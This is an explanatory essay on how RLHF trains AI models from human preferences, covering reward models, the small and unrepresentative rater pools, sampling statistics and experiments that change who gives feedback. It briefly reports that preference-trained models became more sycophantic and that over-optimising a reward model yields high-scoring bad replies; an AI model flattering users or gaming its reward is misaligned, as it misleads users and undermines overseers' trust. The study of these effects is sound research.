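# Whose values should an AI system serve when its users' preferences are subjective, differ and change?

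## How an AI system learns from people's preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After its first training, on a vast body of text, such a model only continues the text it receives. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model at this stage may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further, and much of this later training relies on human judgment. People compare different answers to the same request and mark the one they like better, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers of that kind. Few people do this marking compared with the number who use the assistant, and for many requests those users would not all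 have marked the same answer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine two groups of users who send an assistant the message "I'm struggling with a loss." One group wants a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it. The other wants a secular reply, perhaps a reminder that healing takes time. Both replies are kind, and neither contains a mistake. The disagreement is realistic, since many people rely on religion in grief, as Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, and many others do not. The assistant could ask the sender what would help, or it could leave faith out of its reply, but leaving it out gives the secular users what they want and the religious users less than they want.

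### Feedback providers, end users and other people affected

A *feedback provider* is a person whose ratings, comparisons or written comments a developer uses to train or test an AI system. In the example, this might be a contractor who reads the message about loss and two possible replies, then picks one reply. She is probably not in mourning herself, and she does not know who wrote the message or whether a person wrote it.

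The *end user* is the bereaved person who types the message into the finished assistant, and who usually had no part in training it. The reply may also affect people who never use the assistant. A brother planning the funeral with the user has a stake in what the assistant suggests, and so does the local priest if assistants routinely refer mourners to counsellors and never to priests.

Several groups of people influence which preferences a model learns. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and ask whose preferences the model ended up with. Contractors supplied the judgments, but researchers wrote their instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers, mostly people trying out the company's models, supplied most of the requests.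 Some customers build products for other people, and the two groups can want different things. For example, a company may prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The contractors could not see the setting in which a reply would appear. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences.

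### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method behind InstructGPT is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number that rates the attempt, and shifts towards attempts that get higher numbers. In a game, that number is the score. There is no formula for how good a condolence message is, so RLHF estimates the number from people's choices.

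Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write example answers to prompts, the text that users submit. They then used a set of about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer requests instead of merely continuing them. After this preparation, the method has three steps.

**People compare answers.** The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For InstructGPT, this step covered about 33,000 prompts. Developers ask for comparisons largely because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

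What the system learns depends heavily on what the developer tells the feedback providers to look for. Two people asked to "pick the more helpful reply" to the message about loss can disagree about which reply that is. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that people agree on words such as "helpful" and "harmless" only while the words stay vague, and that in practice whoever writes the guidelines and whoever gives the ratings determine what they mean. They distinguish *prescriptive* from *descriptive* instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, the developer defines the words in detail, for instance with a rule that a reply should not bring up religion unless the user has done so, and a provider who picks the religious reply has then made an error. Descriptive instructions let each provider interpret the words, so a split between religious and secular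 choices is information about the providers. OpenAI's instructions for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web, were prescriptive, while Anthropic's early work mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

**The developer fits a reward model.** A reward model gives each answer one number that predicts how much people will prefer it. It is usually a language model too, altered so that it puts out a score where it would otherwise put out text. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply A has the score rA and reply B has the score rB, then

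P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where P is the probability that a person picks A, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the religious reply scores 2 and the secular reply scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The reward model thus predicts that the religious reply will win 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

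Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, because the developer has people's choices and needs the scores. A computer adjusts the model to make those choices as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, it computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives the reply the person chose. The penalty is about 0.31 if that reply scores 1 point higher than the other and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the computer adjusts the model more strongly to raise the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. Because the reward model works from the text of the prompt and reply, it can then score replies that no one has judged.

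The formula treats each choice as a noisy measurement of the reply's underlying strength, but it does not distinguish between sources of that noise. A figure of 73% fits a population of people who waver between the replies just as well as one in which 73 people in 100 firmly want the religious reply and 27 firmly do not.

**Developers use the reward model to train the language model.** The language model generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, relying on the reward model in place of the contractors. The reward model only approximates their judgments, so training too hard for high scores can produce replies that score well but are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves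 away from its starting point. They can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and fitting a new reward model to them.

Three later techniques change parts of this procedure. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. With *AI-generated feedback*, a language model compares the replies instead of people, often using principles that people wrote, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Written rules*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how the company intends its models to behave, so the people who write them make some of the decisions that raters would otherwise make.

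RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, according to Lambert, and outsiders do not know how much of the feedback used to train the newest models comes from people and how much from AI. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. No such check exists for the message about loss. Developers can use AI feedback there, but whose preferences count is still an open question, because someone chose the principles and the judging model acquired its own leanings from earlier training.

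### Subjective, idiosyncratic and unstable preferences

A *subjective preference* is one about which no fact independent of the person seems to settle who is right. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Two readers can disagree about that without either being wrong, but two people who disagree about who was president of the United States in 2006 cannot both be right. Researchers call a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person *ground truth*. Whether matters of taste and value really lack it is a separate philosophical question.

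An *idiosyncratic preference* varies between individuals in ways that their age, sex, country or politics do not predict. Suppose a user writes that she has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The AI system could briskly tell her to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, or it could sympathise first and then suggest a single quick run-through. Two sisters of nearly the same age who live in the same town and vote for the same party may well want different replies, and knowing those facts would not help a developer guess which sister wants which.

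An *unstable preference* varies within one person with time, wording or circumstances. A man may want only comfort from an assistant on the night his wife dies. Six weeks later, he may send the same words and want a list of the offices he has to notify. A reward model whose only context is the message will score a given reply identically on both dates. Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which the reward for an action in a given situation stays fixed, and Lambert stresses that human preferences fit this assumption badly because they drift with experience. They may even drift during labelling, as a person judges one example after another, although the training treats each judgment as independent of the last.

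A preference can have some of these properties without the others. A lifelong dislike of gushing prose is subjective and perhaps idiosyncratic, but it is stable. A preference for metric units is also mildly subjective, but a person's country predicts it almost perfectly. This difference affects whom a developer should recruit. If country predicts a preference, a few people from each country may reveal most of the variation. If nothing the developer can observe predicts it, matching recruits to users on observable characteristics helps little, and the developer has to ask more people. In both cases, the developer has to ask the same people again to learn how their preferences change from week to week.

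### Preferences and values

People also use "preference" for things that differ greatly in importance. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback and found that the papers used "preference" and "value" loosely, with overlapping meanings. Some papers used "preference" to mean a taste in style, others a principle of behaviour. "Values" could mean what matters in itself, socially acceptable conduct, or decisions unlikely to do harm.

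In ordinary speech, a value is stronger than a preference. It is a guiding principle or a life goal, tends to hold across situations, and may carry more moral weight. A devout user who likes short replies is annoyed by a long one, but she has a more serious complaint if the assistant treats her faith as something to get over. Kirk and colleagues therefore expect users to mind a clash with their values more than a clash with their preferences.

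A comparison does not show which of the two lay behind it. The contractor who picks the secular reply may hold that machines have no business invoking God, or she may just have found the other reply wordy, and the record of her choice is the same in both cases. (Reinforcement learning adds a third meaning, in which a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward. Here the word always has its moral sense.)

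### The claim of Kirk and colleagues

The review by Kirk and colleagues concludes that developers will always have to deal with "unstable and idiosyncratic preferences across end users", but can take practical steps to approximate the distribution of those preferences better, by recruiting a more varied set of feedback providers. The distribution is the set of things users want, together with the share of users who want each one. If 55% of the people who write to an assistant about a loss want a religious reply and 45% want a secular one, a pool of feedback providers matches that distribution when its members split in the same proportions.

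They worried that the existing pools of people giving feedback were small and unrepresentative, with fewer than 100 people in most of the work they reviewed. To widen these pools, they suggested that a developer could draw a sample that mirrors a stated population, or invite the affected communities to take part in the design. It could also borrow from juries and elections when deciding how much weight to give each person. They wanted every item of feedback labelled with a code for the person who gave it, so that disagreement between people stays visible in the data.

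The claim that wider recruitment brings a system closer to its users' preferences is modest, but it depends on three conditions that may not hold. The new recruits must differ from the existing ones in their preferences, not just in their backgrounds. Training must preserve the resulting mix of judgments when it condenses them into one score. The judgments must also reflect preferences durable enough that a contractor's choice today helps predict what a user will want a year later. Even if the system approximated users' preferences perfectly and showed that they split 55 to 45 over the religious reply, the developer would still have to decide whether to give everyone the majority's reply or give each user the reply they would have chosen.

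## Records and sampling statistics on how few people give the feedback

The advice to recruit a more varied set of feedback providers came from a review by Kirk and colleagues. They recorded, where they could, how many people had given the feedback in each published paper and who those people were. Their search ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so the figures are out of date, but few developers have published comparable ones since.

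### What developers reported up to 2023

For their review, Kirk and colleagues searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the language section of a large preprint server. They looked for titles with at least two keywords such as "human", "feedback" or "value", and found 175 papers after removing duplicates. Two of the researchers read the abstracts and introductions. They kept papers on attempts to adapt an AI system to human preferences or values, if these dealt mainly with language and contained an experiment, dataset or model. As a check, both judged the same 70 papers, and they agreed on 82%. The selection left 57 papers, whose references led to another 38, for a total of 95. The figures about raters come from the 50 papers that trained large language models on human feedback. The other 45 evaluated models, predicted preferences from social media or used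 older kinds of model.

In most of these papers, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. Kirk and colleagues list eight examples, including InstructGPT. The claim is better supported for those eight than for the field, because most of the 50 papers did not describe their workforce. Only nine documented it well, for example with a demographic breakdown. In the dataset behind Anthropic's early assistant, about 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and for OpenAI's WebGPT, five people supplied half. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples or judging outputs.

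Kirk and colleagues describe the typical rater as an English-speaking crowdworker in the United States, aged 25 to 34. That description fits some projects better than others. Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collects the information about raters in the documentation for six families of models. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Of OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Most people in both groups had degrees, at least 70% of Anthropic's raters and 90% of OpenAI's.

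The companies also chose their raters differently. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Anthropic did not filter for agreement but favoured the most prolific workers. Both choices affect how well the raters can represent users.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and graded the answers from 0 to 4. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama projects earned high grades. OpenAI published nothing about its labellers after InstructGPT. Anthropic stated that for Claude 4 it works with several "data work platforms", which manage the people who compare and test outputs, but gave no numbers. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons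 for Llama 2, but not how many people made them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. Twelve criteria cover how a company acquires its data, and three of those concern data that people produce for the company: its main sources, the instructions to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The companies averaged 31% on the twelve. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, which is one criterion out of twelve. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, so they met none of the three about human work. IBM met all twelve, which suggests that the other companies' secrecy is mostly a choice. But the criteria do not cover how many people gave feedback or how evenly they shared the work, so a company could get full marks even if five people supplied half its ratings.

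When the number of people giving feedback is not reported, it may still be large. Chalkidis cites journalists who have reported on data work outsourced around the world, mainly to the Global South, and such a workforce may be far larger than 40. Its skills may also differ. Wan and colleagues list Turing and Mercor, which recruit professionals such as programmers, among the newer suppliers of human-made data. Paying experts makes sense where there is a correct answer, because a good programmer is better than most users at spotting a bug. It is less clear what would make someone an expert on whether a stranger wants a religious or a secular reply to news of a death.

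Developers have also moved part of the work from people to AI judges. According to Chalkidis, Meta acknowledged that most of Llama 3's training data after the first stage came from models, and the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not make clear whether or how the companies used human judgments. An outsider can learn little about such a system by counting raters. A million verdicts from one model are more like a million ratings from one person than the opinions of a million people, although the model learned from text that very many people wrote.

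Some makers of public datasets have become more open. Nvidia first released its preference dataset HelpSteer2 with only the average of several people's scores for each answer, but later added the individual scores, which show where raters disagreed (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*). The paper cites an analysis of HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. It also compares building such a dataset to running a survey. If that comparison is right, a century of work on sampling applies to these datasets.

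### Random error in a small group

Suppose a developer could do what no developer has reported doing, and draw 40 people at random from all its users. It asks each of them which reply they would want to the message about loss. Even if the users as a whole split evenly, the 40 probably will not. The typical size of the gap is the standard error,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of users who want the religious reply and n is the number of people asked. With p = 0.5 and n = 40, this gives 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. Nobody should be surprised if 35% or 65% of the sample picks the religious reply.

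If 55% of users want the religious reply, a random sample of 40 will contain a secular majority about one time in five and will split evenly one time in ten. Small groups fare worse because a sample can miss them entirely. If a faith's members make up 2% of users, a random sample of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of them. The developer would need to sample 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member, and that person may not be typical of the faith.

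Asking more people reduces random error, but slowly, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked. Going from 40 people to 160 halves the margin, and reducing it to 3 percentage points takes nearly 1,100 people. The total number of users hardly affects the margin, so 40 people chosen at random represent a billion users about as well as they represent a million.

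Small samples are not alarming where people agree. If 99% of users would reject a reply that mocks the bereaved, the standard error with 40 people is under 2 percentage points, and the developer will correctly learn that users reject such replies. Small samples are also less of a concern when instructions are prescriptive, because a few careful people may be enough to apply a definition that the developer has already written.

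### Unequal shares and repeated ratings

The 40 people in that calculation each had an equal say. Where a few raters do most of the work, the group behaves like a smaller one. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted, independent people who would give an estimate of the same precision. For raters whose opinion on a question stays fixed, it is

effective sample size = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

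where each s is one person's share of the ratings. If 40 people each supply 1/40, the sum is 40 × (1/40)², which is 1/40, and the formula gives back 40.

In Anthropic's dataset, about 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. The most favourable assumption is that each supplied 4%. Their squared shares then add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, and 1 divided by 0.032 is about 31. Everyone else can only add to the sum and so lower the result, so the whole group counts for at most about 31 people, however many thousands supplied the other 20%. The figure could easily be lower. If one of the 20 had supplied a fifth of all the feedback and the other 19 had supplied 60% between them, it would be at most 17. For WebGPT, five people with 10% each give a ceiling of 20, and a margin of error of about 22 points on an evenly split question.

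These ceilings assume that a rater who wants religious language in one reply wants it in all of them. Real ratings are less uniform. A person who usually likes short answers will sometimes pick a long one because the short one was wrong, and so her second rating adds something to her first. Survey statisticians measure how much with the *design effect*, the factor by which a sampling method inflates the squared error compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If each person gives m ratings, it is

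design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × c

where c is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If c is 0, knowing one of her ratings tells you nothing about the next, and each counts in full. If c is 1, all her ratings after the first are worthless for learning about other people. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, now counted in people who give one rating each.

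Suppose 40 people each give 1,000 ratings and c is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, so the 40,000 ratings are equivalent to about 396 independent ones. The developer could pay the same 40 people for ten times as many ratings, or collect 40,000 ratings from 80 people instead.

| Correlation between one person's ratings (c) | 40 people, 1,000 ratings each | 40 people, 10,000 ratings each | 80 people, 500 ratings each |
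|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,640 | 3,961 | 6,678 |
| 0.1 | 396 | 400 | 786 |
| 0.3 | 133 | 133 | 265 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the extra 360,000 ratings raise the effective sample size by four. It can never exceed the number of people divided by the correlation, here 40/0.1 = 400. Doubling the number of people nearly doubles the effective sample size without requiring more ratings, although the new people have to be found and trained. The extra ratings may still be useful because they cover more prompts, and a reward model has to learn about recipes and tax forms as well as grief.

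This is why Meta's 1.4 million comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing how many people made them. At the same correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 400 independent comparisons if 40 people had made them and over 300,000 if 40,000 people had. The correlation c is also unknown, and it surely depends on the question. It should be low where the ratings mostly reflect mistakes in the answers, and high for matters of faith or politics, where people carry the same view from one prompt to the next. A small group of raters is therefore least informative on the questions that divide users most.

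### Selection bias

Real raters signed up for a platform, passed a screening test and accepted the pay, so they are not the random sample of users assumed so far. If any of these steps is correlated with people's preferences, the sample is biased, and recruiting more people in the same way reproduces the bias.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the resulting error. Give every user two numbers. The first is 1 if the user takes part and 0 if not. The second records the opinion, say 1 for the religious reply and 0 for the secular one. Then

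error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where the error is the participants' average opinion minus the average among all users. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and opinion, f is the fraction of users who take part, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion among all users, which for an even split is 0.5.

The error equals the two numbers' covariance divided by f. Their covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A number that is 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term.

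For example, in a population of ten users, five want the religious reply and five want the secular one. Four of the ten take part, three of them from the religious side, so the participants' average is 0.75, while the true average is 0.5. The correlation between taking part and opinion is 0.408, the middle term is √(0.6/0.4) = 1.225, and σ is 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which equals the error. The identity is algebraic and requires no estimates or assumptions, so it holds for any group, however it formed.

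Suppose 1,000 people volunteer from 100 million users who split evenly, with a correlation of only 0.0005. The fraction f is 0.00001, so the middle term is about 316, and the error is 0.0005 × 316 × 0.5, or 7.9 percentage points. A random sample of 40 has the same standard error, so in Meng's terms the 1,000 volunteers have an effective sample size of 40. The formula f / ((1 − f)ρ²) gives the same result directly.

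A correlation of 0.0005 can do such damage because the largest possible correlation is also tiny when so few users take part. Even if every volunteer wanted the religious reply, it would only reach about 0.003. In this example, roughly 12 in a million users on the religious side and 8 in a million on the secular side volunteer, and the volunteers split 58 to 42. A difference like that could easily arise if, say, the work paid best in more religious countries.

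If the developer keeps recruiting in the same way until it has 100,000 volunteers, they will still split 58 to 42, because the two sides still join at rates of about 12 to 8. The error stays at 7.9 points and the effective sample size stays at 40. The extra people would have helped if the correlation had stayed at 0.0005, but it has risen to 0.005. The margin of error from the usual formula drops from 3 points to 0.3, so the developer becomes more confident in the same wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

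His own example was the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting intention and supporting Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had reported their intentions with that correlation, their answers would have been only as informative as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same problem in a 2024 poll that chose respondents to match the electorate on known characteristics. The errors in Trump's share stayed within two standard errors in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten in California and Texas, where the samples were largest.

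That result matters for the proposal to make raters mirror the users. Matching on age, sex and country removes only the bias that those characteristics explain. It doesn't remove the bias from whatever makes one 30-year-old woman in Manila sign up for rating work while her neighbour does not. Xu and colleagues recommend the standard remedies of defining the target population, setting quotas for its subgroups and reweighting afterwards. These are worth doing, but reweighting reduces the effective sample size. If half the users are devout and only 10 of 100 raters are, each devout rater has to count nine times as much as each of the others, and by the formula for unequal shares the 100 people then count as 36. The correction also works only if the devout people who rate answers for money want the same things as those who don't. Reweighting can't correct for idiosyncratic preferences, because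 no group characteristic predicts them.

Effective sample size has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual one, used for the figures of 31 and 36, reflects only the loss from unequal weights and leaves out selection bias. So 31 is a ceiling for Anthropic's dataset even if its raters were a random draw of users. They were not, and how much lower the true figure is depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

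Nobody can measure this correlation from the ratings alone, because it depends on how the people who gave ratings differ from those who did not, and the dataset includes only the first group. Pollsters can compare their sample with the election result, but developers have no count of what all users wanted, so the 0.0005 above is an illustration. A developer could estimate the correlation better by paying for one small random sample of its users, making persistent efforts to reach those who ignore the first request, and comparing that sample with the regular raters. Volunteers who rate answers inside a live product do not solve the problem, because they also choose whether to take part.

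Meng's identity covers only the error from who takes part and, as he states, treats the recorded answers as accurate. A tired rater who clicks at random, or one who picks what she thinks the company wants, adds a different error. *Big data, big problems* (2021) raises this objection in defence of a very large COVID-19 survey that overestimated vaccination rates in the United States. The survey's designers mainly wanted to spot sudden changes in particular places, and a steady bias did less harm for that purpose. The same may be true of raters, since a group that leans religious will misjudge how many users want a prayer but may still notice that this month's model writes colder condolences than last month's.

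For InstructGPT, the screening test is a more concrete worry than any unknown correlation between people's opinions and whether they took part, because OpenAI deliberately preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers. Rejecting people who overlooked a threat or a slur would be quality control, but if the test rejected people who ranked two acceptable answers differently from the researchers, it narrowed the range of preferences. That range would have stayed narrow even if OpenAI had hired ten times as many people through the same test.

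### From the raters to the model

An outsider could not work out how the finished model behaves even from complete records of who gave the feedback, because its behavior also depends on the instructions, the choice of prompts and the rules for discarding data. Two companies could hire the same 40 people and end up with noticeably different assistants. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic left out comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference, and OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. Both rules remove the cases in which people were nearly indifferent.

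A model's leanings alone don't show whether its raters caused them. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) write of a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and cite a study in which models with more RLHF training expressed more polarised views on gun rights and immigration, and leaned more liberal. They suggest that the narrow group of raters may be part of the reason, but the guidelines, the prompts or the original training text could have produced the same lean. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change the people who give the feedback and hold everything else constant.

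## Experiments that change who gives the feedback

The cleanest experiment would divide raters into groups, train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback, and then give the copies to people who hadn't rated anything. If women fared worse with the copy trained on men's feedback than with the copy trained on women's, and nothing else differed, the choice of raters would have caused the difference. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe a similar design as ideal, but training so many models was beyond the scope of their paper. They let samples of people choose among existing models instead. Another team trained models on separate groups' feedback, but had an AI system grade the results.

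### The argument for a wider pool

The case for recruiting a wider range of raters rests on three claims: people judge the same answer differently depending on who they are, training carries those differences into the model, and users differ from the people who usually do the rating. If all three are true, a wider pool should produce a model that serves users better.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wider pool, a diverse one, which contains many relevant differences, and a representative one, which reflects the makeup of the population. PRISM's researchers tried to make their American and British samples representative by matching them to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which deals with AI-generated images, the researchers wanted a diverse pool. They combined two genders, three generations and five ethnicities into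 30 groups and hired 23 to 25 people for each, whatever the group's share of the population. If 2% of users belong to a faith, a representative pool of 100 raters will contain about two of its members. A diverse pool of the same size might contain 20, which is enough to learn something about what they want, but a simple average of the whole pool would then give them far too much weight.

### Differences between groups of raters

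The PRISM researchers hired 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The participants were born in 75 countries, though about 65% were white. In late 2023, they answered a survey about themselves and how an AI system should behave. Most then talked to some of 21 language models, typically in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divides people where they live.

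Up to four models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

People with different backgrounds raised somewhat different subjects. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But the subjects overlapped a good deal. In one cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists, seven of the people asking were religious and seven were not. People preferred different replies even when the question was the same.

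The models' ranking also depended on whose ratings counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the researchers used only Americans' ratings, and the small open model Mistral 7B rose seven places when they used only Africans' ratings. Some of this movement is probably noise, because PRISM had only 118 participants from Africa, and random samples of 100 people from the whole pool also produced unstable rankings.

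*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who talked to 28 models. Their preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic the researchers examined, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in developers paying for broader samples.

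Not every study finds such differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters made about 23,000 choices between two ways of acting in a described situation, and all demographic groups chose the action that expressed a given trait about equally often. Groups with equal averages can still disagree about particular situations. If older people favoured bluntness at work and younger people favoured it among friends, both groups might choose the blunt action equally often overall.

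### Models trained on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over into models trained on their ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five replies to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The replies came from a small model without safety filters, so that raters would see plenty of objectionable text.

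Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than distances on the five-point scale.

Women were stricter than men on average, but people within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity it was 0.38 among both women and men. In the political and ethnic groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

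The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies of seven language models on each group's ratings. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' writing, and the scores differed slightly by group. Models trained on white raters' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters' feedback, even though white raters had given the original replies lower marks, perhaps because stricter ratings leave more for a model to correct.

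Ali and colleagues also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. Each difference in the table is in percentage points and combines the results for all seven models.

| Change in the training data | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
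| White raters' feedback instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | Toxicity 4.4 points lower |
| Every rating instead of the majority vote | Toxicity 8.4 points lower |
| Every rating instead of unanimous cases only | Toxicity 20.3 points lower |

For toxicity, the rating scale mattered slightly more than the raters' sex, and keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote mattered more than twice as much. The last row probably exaggerates the value of disagreement, because raters were unanimous on only about 260 of the 1,761 replies, and training on so few may account for much of the poor result. Averaging the ratings gives one label per reply, as a majority vote does, but it worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so it seems to help when the minority's ratings still count. A developer that recruits widely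 and then takes majority votes may lose much of the benefit of that wider recruitment.

These comparisons count lower toxicity as success, although the men and women disagreed about toxicity. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard is also just one view of toxicity. If that standard is closer to the women's than to the men's, a model trained on women's ratings will look better for that reason alone.

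The scores can still show that the models behave differently, which is all the claim about training requires, but not that women's feedback made a better model. To find that out, men and women would each have to rate both models' replies. If both sexes found the model trained on women's ratings less toxic and no less useful, that would be a good reason to prefer it. If each sex preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the developer would still have to choose whom to serve. This problem is less serious for the large effects. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, and people who argue over a borderline joke presumably agree more about crude abuse.

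Training can also amplify tastes that most raters share. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models trained on people's preferences wrote longer replies than untrained ones and scored half a point higher for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) on a 1-to-10 scale. Longer replies had also scored better in the original PRISM data. If raters of every background reward long or flattering replies, changing the mix of raters will not stop the model from producing them.

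### Whether users differ from the usual raters

This claim has the least direct evidence. A developer first has to know who its users are. Zhang and colleagues tried to recruit raters in five countries who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity. Where they had no figures on users' ethnicity, they used the census or the best alternative. The first raters their recruiting company supplied were a skewed sample, so they ran a second round aimed at the missing groups and built balanced subsets for each country.

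People's preferences are harder to compare than their backgrounds. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, and some small open models ranked higher. But PRISM had steered people towards contentious subjects, while Chatbot Arena's visitors asked for more help with programming and other practical tasks, so the difference in rankings may have little to do with who the people were. None of these studies compared a developer's usual raters with a random sample of its users.

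### A sample that chooses for everyone

PRISM's third study comes closest to testing the whole argument. The researchers randomly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 of their American participants and averaged the ratings those people had given each model. The model with the highest average became the sample's choice for everyone. The researchers then checked how the American participants as a whole had rated that model, and how non-white people, people who were not men and people under 45 had each rated it. In other versions, they drew 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. They repeated the draws to see how often each kind of sample made a good or bad choice.

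The smaller the sample, the more likely it was to choose a model that the population liked less. This is partly because each participant had rated only some of the models. In a sample of ten, about six people on average had rated any given model, so one or two enthusiasts could be enough to rank it first.

Raters drawn from a single group tended to make worse choices for people outside it. A hundred men made worse choices for the American population as a whole than a hundred people drawn from all of it. A hundred white raters made better choices for the whole population than that mixed sample did, but left non-white people worse off.

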